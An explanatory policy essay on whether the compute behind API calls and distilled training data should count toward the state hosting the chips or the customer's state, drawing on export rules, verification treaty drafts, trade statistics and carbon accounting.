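# Model APIs and inference services as indirect consumption of foreign AI compute

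## What an API call consumes and who could be charged for it

AI compute is the calculating work that specialised chips do to build and run AI models. Most of the advanced chips are in data centres in a small number of countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public clouds that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with little or no AI hardware.

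A laboratory in the South or the Desert can use foreign chips by buying them, renting them, or paying to send requests over the internet to a model that already runs on them abroad. The third route uses an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. An API call is one such request. A model running on the provider's or a cloud company's chips processes it and returns text or other output. Laboratories use these outputs in many ways, including to train their own models. Part of the computation behind a domestic model has then run on foreign chips that the laboratory never owned or rented. If states ever agree to limit AI compute, somebody will have to decide whose limit this computation counts against.

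### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training. During training, software has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error and adjusts the weights. Inference uses the finished model to produce an answer without changing the weights. Engineers measure the computation for both in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Models process text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one.

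Serving compute is the computation used to answer API calls. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts serving compute at two FLOP per parameter per token. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) gives the rule as FLOP ≈ 2 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters and T is the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer. Training on the same tokens takes about three times as much compute because it also requires a backward pass through the model to calculate how each weight should change.

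*How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimates the compute behind a typical answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model probably uses only some of its parameters for any one token, and Epoch AI assumes 100 billion active ones. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 2 × 100 billion × 500, or 10^14 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a second at its rated speed. Epoch AI's rough assumption is that chips serving models reach about 10% of that speed in practice, so the answer occupies the chip for about a second. An inspector who multiplied chip-seconds by the rated speed would therefore record ten times as much compute for the same answer as one who counted operations.

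Long prompts use more electricity, and their electricity use rises faster than their length. Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary query uses 0.3 watt-hours, one with a 10,000-token prompt uses 2.5, and one with a 100,000-token prompt uses almost 40. This is because attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, takes more computation per token as the sequence gets longer. Epoch AI thought providers could probably reduce this computation a good deal, so the last figure may be too high for a modern service.

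Inference uses a significant amount of power in total. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT's billion messages a day drew about 12.5 megawatts continuously, compared with 20 to 25 megawatts over roughly three months to train a model of GPT-4o's class.

The customer, though, usually cannot complete this calculation. It knows how many tokens it bought but not N, which commercial providers tend not to disclose. Epoch AI, for example, had to guess GPT-4o's size and put it between 100 billion and 400 billion parameters.

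### From the chip to the laboratory

As many as four companies can be involved in answering a laboratory's API call: the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre, the provider of the model and a reseller. One firm often fills several of these roles.

The chip owner decides who may use the hardware and has the purchase records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry in which owners and data-centre operators would enter each AI chip and its location, and update the entry at every sale. The registry would identify each chip's owner and location, but not the users whose requests the chip processed.

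Data-centre operators know more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should keep records for governments and already hold most of the information needed. At a minimum, they have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. From these they can probably tell whether a job is training or inference and how much compute it used. They cannot tell what data went into a training run unless they look at the customer's code and files. If an operator rents its machines to a model provider, its customer is the provider, and it cannot separate a foreign laboratory's API calls from the rest of the provider's inference load.

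The model provider holds the weights, sets the price and terms, and can refuse customers. It also has the most useful records. Anthropic's *Data residency*, its documentation for Claude customers, states that each reply comes with counts of input and output tokens and a field for where the inference ran (25 tokens, 150 tokens and "us" in the printed example). By default, inference may run in any available geography. Customers can restrict it to the United States for 1.1 times the price on recent models, but cannot choose any other single country. Providers also see account details. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of mass copying through fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that it traced them through internet addresses and request metadata, and that shared payment methods were among the signs of coordination.

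When a customer buys access through a reseller, the contract is normally with the reseller instead of the model's developer. Some resellers are large cloud companies, such as Amazon's cloud arm AWS, which sells Claude and other firms' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes an option under which AWS may process a request in any of its supported commercial Regions worldwide, at a discount of about 10%. The log entries stay in the Region where the customer made the call, so an inspector who found the log would know where the request started but would need other evidence to learn which country's chips processed it. Other resellers are proxy services that pass on access without the provider's permission and mix many buyers' requests together.

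The laboratory at the end of the chain controls the prompts and how the answers are used. Its own files are the only records sure to contain the reason for the call. Everyone further up the chain can count tokens and perhaps guess why the call was made.

### Renting chips and buying answers

Cloud companies sell both machine time and access to hosted models, and buyers of machine time control far more. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sets out the terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends. Under "infrastructure as a service", the customer gets processing, storage and networks, and can run arbitrary software on them. Under "software as a service", the customer uses the provider's application through a browser or program interface, and controls neither the servers nor the application beyond a few settings. A call to a hosted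 model is software as a service. Heim and colleagues similarly exclude firms that offer only pre-configured models from their definition of a compute provider, but add that applying the same duties to these firms could still help if a government wanted to regulate such services.

A laboratory that rents a thousand chips decides what runs on them. It can train a model from scratch, copy the finished weights to its own disks and end the lease. Renting is so similar to owning that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

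An API customer keeps only the text the model returns. The weights stay on the provider's servers, the customer cannot run a training job on the chips behind the API, and the provider can withdraw the model or close the account.

Compute is also harder to measure for API calls than for chip rentals. A rental bill lists chips and hours, so anyone who holds it can work out the compute. Model providers process many customers' calls in one batch on the same hardware, so no one directly measures the compute used to serve a single customer. The provider would have to apportion it by multiplying the customer's tokens by an estimate of compute per token.

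### When the answers become training data

A file of text can be very valuable for training models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A laboratory writes or collects questions, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers, and trains the student on the rest until it answers similar questions in a similar way. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

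A November 2026 Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a small cross-border case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The laboratory pays for the answer once and can train on it any number of times without using the foreign chips again.

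Synthetic data, a broader term than distillation, is training data that a model has written. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* distinguishes the two more strictly than most people do. In its terms, a distilled student imitates the teacher's "logits", the raw scores from which the teacher picks its next token, whereas synthetic data is finished text. Because an API typically returns finished text, much of what companies and governments now call distillation would be training on synthetic data under this definition, but the looser usage is now the common one in the public dispute. A laboratory can also benefit without copying any text, by asking the teacher to grade the student's attempts and training on the grades.

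Producing a distilled model takes computation for training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs and training the student. According to Epoch AI, policies with compute thresholds typically count only the student's training. Generating the outputs can take substantial compute. For phi-4, whose developers relied heavily on text from GPT-4o, it took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI regards phi-4 as a relatively extreme example.

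Ordinary use and distillation run on the same chips at the same cost per token. A programmer who asks for help with a bug, or a firm that has a contract translated, doesn't use the answer to train a model. The Shanghai project also asked for translations, but it put them into a training set. A single call doesn't reveal whether a laboratory will train on the output. Anthropic concedes that one distillation prompt may look benign, and relies on patterns such as tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, sent from many coordinated accounts and all targeting the same narrow skill.

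### The national compute account

A national compute account, for now hypothetical, would record how much AI compute belongs to each state. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive governance.

Proposals for stricter agreements show why states would want such a record, since no party will accept a limit if it cannot check the others' totals. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), parties would locate, inventory and consolidate their large clusters of AI chips within 120 days, and would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. One aim is to limit "breakout", an attempt by one party to build superintelligence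 before the others can stop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that allied states share aggregated information about the data centres and cloud computing jobs in their jurisdiction. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that custodians of AI hardware report the computation it performs to their own governments and to an international agency, which would then agree on limits with the member states.

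Whether inspectors count chips or the computation those chips perform, they would most naturally record the figure in the country where the chips are located. A laboratory that sends ten million API calls to a model hosted abroad would then add nothing to its own country's total. Aguirre's method addresses part of this problem by including the teacher's training compute, as well as the student's, in the figure for a distilled model. But he calculates the figure per model, so if two laboratories distil the same teacher, its whole training run is counted for each student. That makes some sense as a warning about what the student may be able to do, but national totals built this way would count the same run twice.

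The compute behind an API call could plausibly be attributed to three states. The host state is where the chips are located. The provider's state is where the company that sells access to the model has its headquarters. The customer's state is that of the laboratory that receives the answers or, where ownership is layered, that of its ultimate parent company. Existing legal principles cover the first two. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its soil under the territorial principle, and over a data centre abroad through the company that runs it under the nationality principle. Neither claim guarantees control. The customer's state may have no authority over the chips or the provider, but it does have authority over the laboratory.

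A call from Zurich can involve three states. Listings that AWS published for customers in Switzerland and Austria include an option for Claude Sonnet 4.5, available from its Zurich Region, that sends requests to data centres in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Germany. Suppose a laboratory with a Swiss parent company uses this option and its request goes to Sweden. The host state is Sweden, the provider's state is the United States, where AWS and Anthropic both have their headquarters, and the customer's state is Switzerland. If the laboratory sends the same prompt to the same model an hour later, the request may go to Spain, which would then be the host state.

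No rule in force appears to settle whether the serving compute behind those answers should count toward Switzerland, and most of the options adapt rules from related cases. A territorial rule would count the compute toward the host state, regardless of who made the call. A consumption rule would count it toward the customer's state, because the laboratory uses the result there. A narrower rule would count it toward the customer's state only when the answers become training data, so compute used for translation and coding help would still count toward the host state. The last option is to stop counting API calls and restrict the transfer of capability directly, by limiting who may buy answers from the strongest models and what buyers may do with them.

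## Leaving the compute with the state that hosts the chips

If the Swiss laboratory's request runs in Sweden, a territorial account adds the compute to Sweden's total and leaves Switzerland's unchanged. Nobody appears to have argued for applying this rule to API calls specifically. It extends the way verification proposals already count chips, and US export officials long treated cloud computing similarly.

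The first argument for attributing compute to the state that hosts the chips is that it can be inspected. Chips and their power supply have a physical location, so an inspector who knows how many chips a building holds can calculate the most computation they could perform. One Nvidia H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the half-precision format common in AI work, so 1,000 of them can perform at most about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. That limit covers the owner's training runs, local customers' use and every answer sold abroad, so the inspector doesn't have to read prompts or find out who sent them.

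Assigning compute to the state that hosts the chips counts each operation once, because a chip is in only one country at a time. Assigning it to the customer's state as well would count operations twice unless the host's total were reduced by the same amount, which the two states would have to agree on.

Control is also a reason to count the compute toward the host state. The host state can send officials to the site, cut the power or order the operator to drop a customer, and the customer's state can do none of this. The laboratory using the API has bought a product and doesn't run a factory abroad. A government that fears a breakout by a rival has good reason to worry about whoever could redirect ten thousand chips overnight, and an API customer cannot do that.

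### Counting at known sites

The detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements already track compute by site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its Article V would require each party to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility declared to an international technical body. Each party would also file a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips within its jurisdiction, and update it at least every 90 days. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states would both coordinate with the technical body, so the chips should leave one register as they enter the other.

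This is close to a territorial account, but MIRI's draft sets no national compute allowance. It limits individual training runs instead, banning those above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Answering API calls doesn't do that, so on a plain reading, the inference compute used to produce training data that a laboratory buys isn't part of any training run.

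Articles IV and V of the draft, which set the training limits and the chip rules, do not cover model answers sold to foreigners. Inspectors would check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and the draft aims to let existing models stay in use. MIRI's researchers concede that they focus on training and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. They think such controls would be necessary if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference.

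*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has a similar emphasis. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. The report covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but says that states may later have to address inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds tamper-evident cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks of buildings against their design documents to find hidden rooms, and infrared images from satellites or aircraft to find undeclared data centres. All of these work equally well whether the customers are domestic or foreign. The 2025 paper comes closest to examining customers when it proposes checking what a company claims to be doing, since spending $1 billion on compute for weather simulations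 could be suspicious.

The weakness of a territorial account is that it depends on a complete list of sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one. A territorial account misses anything run at an undeclared site, including any answers sold from it. A rule that attributes compute to customers would miss the same activity if it relied on the host's records, so this is only a weak objection to the territorial rule in particular.

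### Computing as a service in US export law

For almost 18 years, the United States held that selling computation to a foreigner was not an export. Its Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In October 2008 the Bureau received a letter asking whether the rules covered grid and cloud computing. It answered in an advisory opinion dated 13 January 2009 that they do not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). Sending the customer software or manuals that were not publicly available could still be an export.

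The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of any results the customer took home, because the customer received the primary benefit of them. (A supporter of attributing the compute to the customer's state could cite that last point too.) The Bureau also considered a rule that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely. It decided that the rule did not apply where a cloud service drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which of them a given user had reached. A provider that processes many customers' API calls in one batch could make a similar argument.

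A US provider did, however, need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that it would. Treasury sanctions could also apply.

Two more opinions followed, including "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" on 11 January 2011 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Advisory Opinions*). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the 2009 and 2011 opinions were then the only formal guidance on cloud computing from any US export agency.

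The third opinion, which is the closest to an API call, concerned online stores whose customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (13 November 2014), the Bureau reasoned that the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Foreign government users could therefore run restricted encryption software on a US server without the licence they might need to receive a copy. A language model served through an API works the same way, since the user sends a prompt and receives text while the weights stay on the server. The Bureau added that there may be an export of technology in such a case, so an answer containing controlled technical detail might need a licence whether or not the computation does.

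These opinions are useful but indirect support for a territorial account, because they settle whether a provider needs a licence and don't assign compute to any country. The 2009 opinion also rested on the facts in the letter, which described customers running programs that the provider could not see. A model provider supplies the program itself and can log every prompt. The Bureau warned that different facts might bring different obligations, so it might have answered differently about a laboratory collecting a million answers as training data. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the Bureau's November 2026 restriction on rented chips a significant exception to the 2009 guidance.

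### How trade statistics record an AI service

Statisticians have also had to decide where a cloud service comes from, though they measure it in money. Their rules are in two manuals, both updated in 2025. The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring an economy's output, and the International Monetary Fund's balance-of-payments manual is the standard for recording transactions between residents of different economies. The IMF released the seventh edition of its manual on 20 March, according to its *Release of New Standards for Macroeconomic Statistics (BPM7)* (2025). The UN Economic and Social Council adopted its resolution on the new SNA, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), on 10 June.

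The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for both manuals, gives the example of a business in country A that buys computing from a cloud establishment in country B. Country B records an export and country A an import, under computer and information services. A respondent to the consultation on the chapter complained that it didn't mention AI services, and the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposed naming "artificial intelligence computing services" in the section on cloud computing.

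The import is recorded at the price paid, so if a provider halves its price per token, the recorded import for the same calls also halves, even though the chips do the same amount of work. The FLOP used therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

The draft chapter supports the idea that an API customer runs no factory abroad. A customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server counts as the server's economic owner if it bears the operating risk. The chapter then treats the contract as a financial lease, which is closer to buying the machine. A laboratory that pays per token for a share of a pooled service has no such contract, so it has bought a service and owns nothing in the data centre.

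It is harder to say which country exports the service. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft that IMF staff prepared with other statisticians, works through a case with three countries. Users in country A pay 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in country C, which passes on 60 to cover the operating costs of its data centre in country B. Ideally, A would record an import of 100 from B, and B would record 40 in dividends to C. In practice, the Working Group recommends following the payments, so that A imports 100 from C and C imports 60 from B, because the location of data processing often changes and even the providers cannot easily determine it.

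For software as a service, which includes ordinary API calls, the draft goes further and attributes the sale to whoever signed the contract, even if the customer has chosen a data centre in its own country. So if the Swiss laboratory's contract is with a company in the United States, Switzerland records an import from the United States, whether the request ran in Sweden or Spain.

The practical rule therefore identifies the provider's state, or sometimes only the place that issues the bills. Several cloud billing centres are in Luxembourg, and the Working Group warns that following payments through them can distort the picture. Tax planning distorts it further. Ireland and the Netherlands, with 2% of the combined GDP of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), accounted for 53% of its members' computer-service exports in 2016. An account of AI compute that copied this method could attribute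 compute from chips in Sweden to Luxembourg.

The statisticians' difficulty does, however, lend some support to the territorial rule. A statistician has to trace a customer's invoice back to a data centre, while an inspector is already at the data centre and can count what is there. If a provider moves a request from Sweden to Spain, the inspectors at both sites still have correct totals, though neither knows that the Swiss laboratory was involved.

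Every export has a matching import, and the draft chapter places the consumption of a computing service wherever the customer's own production takes place. For a laboratory that buys training data, that is the laboratory's country. Trade statistics therefore record both the seller's and the buyer's economies, while an account that assigns the compute only to the host state leaves out the buyer's.

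### Buying answers abroad

The main objection to a territorial account is that a state can meet a limit at home and buy more compute elsewhere. Suppose a state has nearly used up its allowance, and one of its laboratories needs a large set of worked solutions to train a new model. Generating them at home would push the state over its limit, so the laboratory buys them through an API hosted in another country. Only the new model's training counts toward the state's total, so the state has fully complied.

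Supporters can reply that the host's own limit already covers the compute. If a host state may perform 10^27 FLOP a year and its data centres use 10^25 on foreign customers' calls, it has 10^25 less for everything else. The purchase changes who benefits from the host's allowance without adding to the two states' combined total. Counting the compute against the customer's limit as well would count the same computation twice. This is a good answer if the aim is to limit the world's total AI compute.

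Leaving the compute with the host state works only if that state has a limit. If the seller's chips are in a state that has signed nothing, the laboratory's state reports a low total, the host reports nothing, and the compute goes uncounted. Under MIRI's draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members use export controls to keep such chips from non-members. That would close the gap if it worked, but chips that a non-member already owns would keep running until somebody dealt with them. A provider in a member state may also route a laboratory's requests to a non-member state without the laboratory or its government noticing.

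A host's compute limit can also leave out inference. The thresholds in MIRI's draft, for example, apply to training runs. At Epoch AI's estimate of 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer, 100 million answers take 10^22 FLOP, as much as a training run can use under the draft before it needs approval. A laboratory could buy all of these answers to train a student model without the serving compute counting toward any threshold in either country. As a partial safeguard, the draft requires the laboratory's state to give the technical body access to all the training data, including the purchased answers, but only if the student's own training run exceeds 10^22 FLOP.

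A generous limit also weakens the reply. If a host uses only half its allowance, it can sell answers abroad, up to the limit, without giving up any compute it wanted for itself. The combined total would still be within what the parties agreed, but the customer's state would have gained compute that its own limit was supposed to deny it.

When compute is counted against the state that hosts the chips, a foreign customer's use doesn't count toward its own state's limit. How much that matters depends on what the limit is for. A treaty that caps the world's total can still work. Equal limits meant to keep either of two rivals from pulling ahead can't, because one rival could draw on a friendly third state's allowance while the two remained exactly level in the accounts. The host's power to switch off the service doesn't help much here, because the laboratory using it can go on training on the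 answers it has already saved.

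## Charging the compute to the customer's state

A consumption account would remove the advantage of buying answers from a friendly third state. If a rival's laboratory buys answers generated on chips in Sweden, the compute used moves from Sweden's total to the rival's. Supporters could argue that states would limit AI compute because of what it lets other states do, and that a laboratory holding a million good answers has benefited from the chips wherever they are. No government or researcher appears to have proposed such an account for API calls. The nearest precedents are in carbon accounting and in a US export rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

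*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on exports to China in the early 2020s. Companies had built data centres there to rent computing power to Chinese customers, who could not lawfully buy the chips themselves. (Some of the chips may also have gone on to China illegally, according to the article.) A territorial account would attribute all of the rented computing to Southeast Asia rather than China.

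Host states have their own reason to want a consumption account. Under a territorial limit, a small country with cheap electricity could use up its allowance on foreign customers and have little left for its own universities and firms. It might then refuse to host foreign work.

A consumption account can also include compute in a host state that has signed no agreement. The laboratory's own state has to find out what the laboratory bought and add it to its total. It can demand invoices and token counts and punish false ones.

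A territorial figure is still worth keeping because the host state can redirect its chips overnight. A treaty meant to guard against both a sudden breakout and a rival's gradual gains would probably need to count compute by location and by the customer's state.

### Adding and subtracting

The account starts from each state's territorial figure and corrects it twice:

consumption total = compute hosted − compute serving foreigners + compute abroad serving the state's own people and firms

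The following made-up example, in units of 10^24 FLOP a year, shows the effect on three states.

| State | Hosted | Serving foreigners | Bought abroad | Consumption total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 100 | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| All three | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |

State B hosts two and a half times as much compute as A, but A uses slightly more than B. The world total stays at 160, because one state adds every operation that another subtracts.

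That balance depends on both sides recording the same trade, but under a limit the host gains by declaring more foreign use and the customer's state gains by declaring less. If B and C claim to have served 40 units to foreigners, and A and C admit to buying only 30, then no state is charged for the other 10. A territorial account avoids this mismatch because it needs only one figure from each state.

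One remedy would be to let a host subtract compute only after the customer's state has agreed to add the same amount. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a comparable rule, under which a country that sells an emission cut to another must adjust its own record so that the two countries don't both claim it. Under a matching rule for compute, unexplained compute and calls from customers in states outside the agreement would stay on the host's record, which would give the host a reason to find out who its customers are.

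The account also needs a rule for where consumption ends. Suppose the Swiss laboratory trains a student model on answers generated in Sweden, then sells the student's services to firms in Japan. If compute followed the goods to their final buyer, some of the Swedish serving compute would count toward Japan's total, although the Swiss laboratory owns the student model. Carbon accountants normally charge the emissions from making a long-lived machine to the country where the buyer invested in it. If compute accountants also treated a trained model as an investment, the serving compute behind its training data would stay in Switzerland's total.

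### Whether to add the teacher's training

The formula above can charge the customer's state for serving compute alone, or also for part of the compute used to train the teacher. The case for including training compute is that it makes the answers worth buying. Two models with the same number of parameters take about the same compute to run, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Charging only for serving compute would treat their answers as equal.

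The natural way to divide up the training is by use. Let s be the serving compute for one customer's calls, S the serving compute for all the calls the teacher will ever answer, and T the compute that went into training it. The customer's state is then charged

s + T × (s ÷ S), which equals s × (1 + T ÷ S)

The training share therefore adds a fixed percentage to serving compute, and each teacher has its own percentage. If training took as much compute as all of the teacher's answers together, every call would count as twice its serving compute. The shares of all customers add up to exactly T, so this method avoids the repeated counting in Anthony Aguirre's proposal, which counts all of the teacher's training compute toward every student. The size of the share for real models depends on figures that commercial providers mostly don't disclose.

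Even the provider cannot know S until it retires the model, because S depends on how many calls the model answers. An accountant would have to use a forecast and correct it later, perhaps after a limit had already applied to the laboratory's state.

A more basic problem is how to account for the state where the training took place. Unless that state subtracts the share of training compute it passes on, the national totals will add up to more than the compute the world's chips performed. Subtraction makes some sense for the emissions from exported steel, because the steel leaves the country. But when a US company sells answers, it keeps the weights on its servers and can use them for anything else it likes. If the share were subtracted, the United States could lower its recorded training compute by selling more API access, without giving up any capability.

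Charging only serving compute avoids this, because those operations served one customer. However, the resulting figure is a poor measure of how much the laboratory learned. A training share is better suited to a separate estimate of capability than to a total that states have agreed to limit.

### The precedent in carbon accounting

Governments have dealt with a similar question about greenhouse gases for decades. Under the UN climate convention, each country reports the emissions that occur on its own territory. A car factory's emissions count toward the country where the factory stands, even if every car goes abroad. The exception is emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft, which countries report separately, outside their national totals, because they could not agree on whose they were. API calls that a provider moves between countries from hour to hour could end up in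 a similar category.

Consumption-based accounts apply the same correction as the formula above: territorial emissions, minus those from making exports, plus those from making imports. The difficulty is that goods have long supply chains. A car sold in Switzerland may come from Germany and contain steel from China that a mill made with Australian coal. Economists trace these chains with input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. If A is the table of inputs needed per unit of output, and y is the list of final purchases, then total output x must cover both:

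x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)^−1 y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per unit gives the emissions behind any set of purchases, including emissions from suppliers' suppliers.

Consumption-based figures can be very different from territorial ones. Official statistics put the United Kingdom's territorial emissions for 2021 at roughly 430 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the emissions from producing what its residents consumed at roughly 700 million. In 2010, Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira estimated that producing traded goods and services caused 23% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2004. They also found that imports accounted for more than 30% of consumption emissions in several rich European countries, including Switzerland.

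Exporting countries know they would gain from consumption-based accounting. In 2009, Li Gao, one of China's climate negotiators, said that 15% to 25% of China's emissions came from making goods for the rest of the world and that consumers should take responsibility for them. But climate treaties still use territorial figures. A government can count the fuel burned on its territory from records it already collects, and it can regulate the factories that burn it. Consumption figures rely on other countries' data, arrive years late and vary with the tables used. Using them would also make a government answer for foreign factories that it cannot inspect or close.

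Only some of these objections apply to API calls. The supply chain is much shorter, with a few companies between the chip and the laboratory, and the provider already counts every token. An input-output table would be unnecessary, and it would work badly because it measures cloud services in money. The jurisdiction problem still applies, because Switzerland cannot inspect a data centre in Sweden and depends on a US company to report how much compute a Swiss laboratory used.

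Some economists would split responsibility between producer and consumer. In 2007, Manfred Lenzen and colleagues proposed that each firm in a supply chain keep a share of the emissions based on how much value it adds and pass the rest on to its buyers. Applied to an API, this would probably leave most of the compute with the seller, since a model provider adds a great deal of value to the electricity and chip time it buys. The host and customer states could instead take half each, which would keep the world total correct and give both a reason to keep records. But any fixed fraction is a political choice, and half of the compute a state buys could still fall outside its limit.

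A different adjustment may be more useful for AI. Astrid Kander and colleagues suggested in 2015 that exporters subtract the emissions from their exports at the world-average rate for their industry instead of their own rate. An AI account could similarly charge a standard number of FLOP per token. Customers' states could then estimate the compute they buy from token counts, without knowing each model's exact size. The standard would need several size classes, because an answer from a model with a trillion active parameters takes about 100 times the compute of one from a model with 10 billion.

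Governments can also act on imported emissions without changing any country's emissions inventory. The European Union's carbon border charge makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them abroad, but those emissions still count toward the country where the goods were made. The US government has done something similar with computing power.

### The US rule on remote access

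The US rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" is the closest existing rule to a consumption account, because whether a company needs a licence depends on where the user of the computing power has its headquarters, even when the chips are in another country. But it is a licensing rule, and it doesn't set an allowance for any state or calculate how much compute a state has used. According to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

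The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, and the servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. The Bureau reviews applications case by case. The rule is already in force, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments.

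The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832. In licence applications, the TPPs of individual chips are added together, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, would exceed the threshold. The threshold is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive every year without a licence. The government issued that rule in January 2025 but never enforced it and has since rescinded it.

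This is a modest number of chips for a large company, but at their rated speed, 758 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over 15 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above that level. Real training is slower, but a restricted company could still do a substantial run without passing the threshold.

The Bureau counts restricted companies' access at a single data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that linked sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system, and that a digital link is enough. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting 1,500 chips between two halves of the same cloud service. But if ten unconnected data centres each provided 757 H100s to restricted companies, none would exceed the threshold, although a national account would include all 7,570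 chips.

### Whose company, and whose customers

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, among them China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. This test covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company but not a Chinese subsidiary of a German company. The test is older than the rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance confirming that it already applied to exports of the chips themselves to any destination outside the United States.

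This is very close to how a consumption account would identify the customer's state. It gives a definite answer for a layered company, provided that somebody knows the ultimate parent. The rule makes the companies that sell the chips responsible for finding out. They should obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The Bureau wants to stop companies from escaping through restructurings and spin-offs.

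A chip seller therefore has to know about its customer's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know that the use is restricted unless it can resolve the doubt before going ahead. In most trade, by contrast, a seller can rely on not having been told how its goods will be used.

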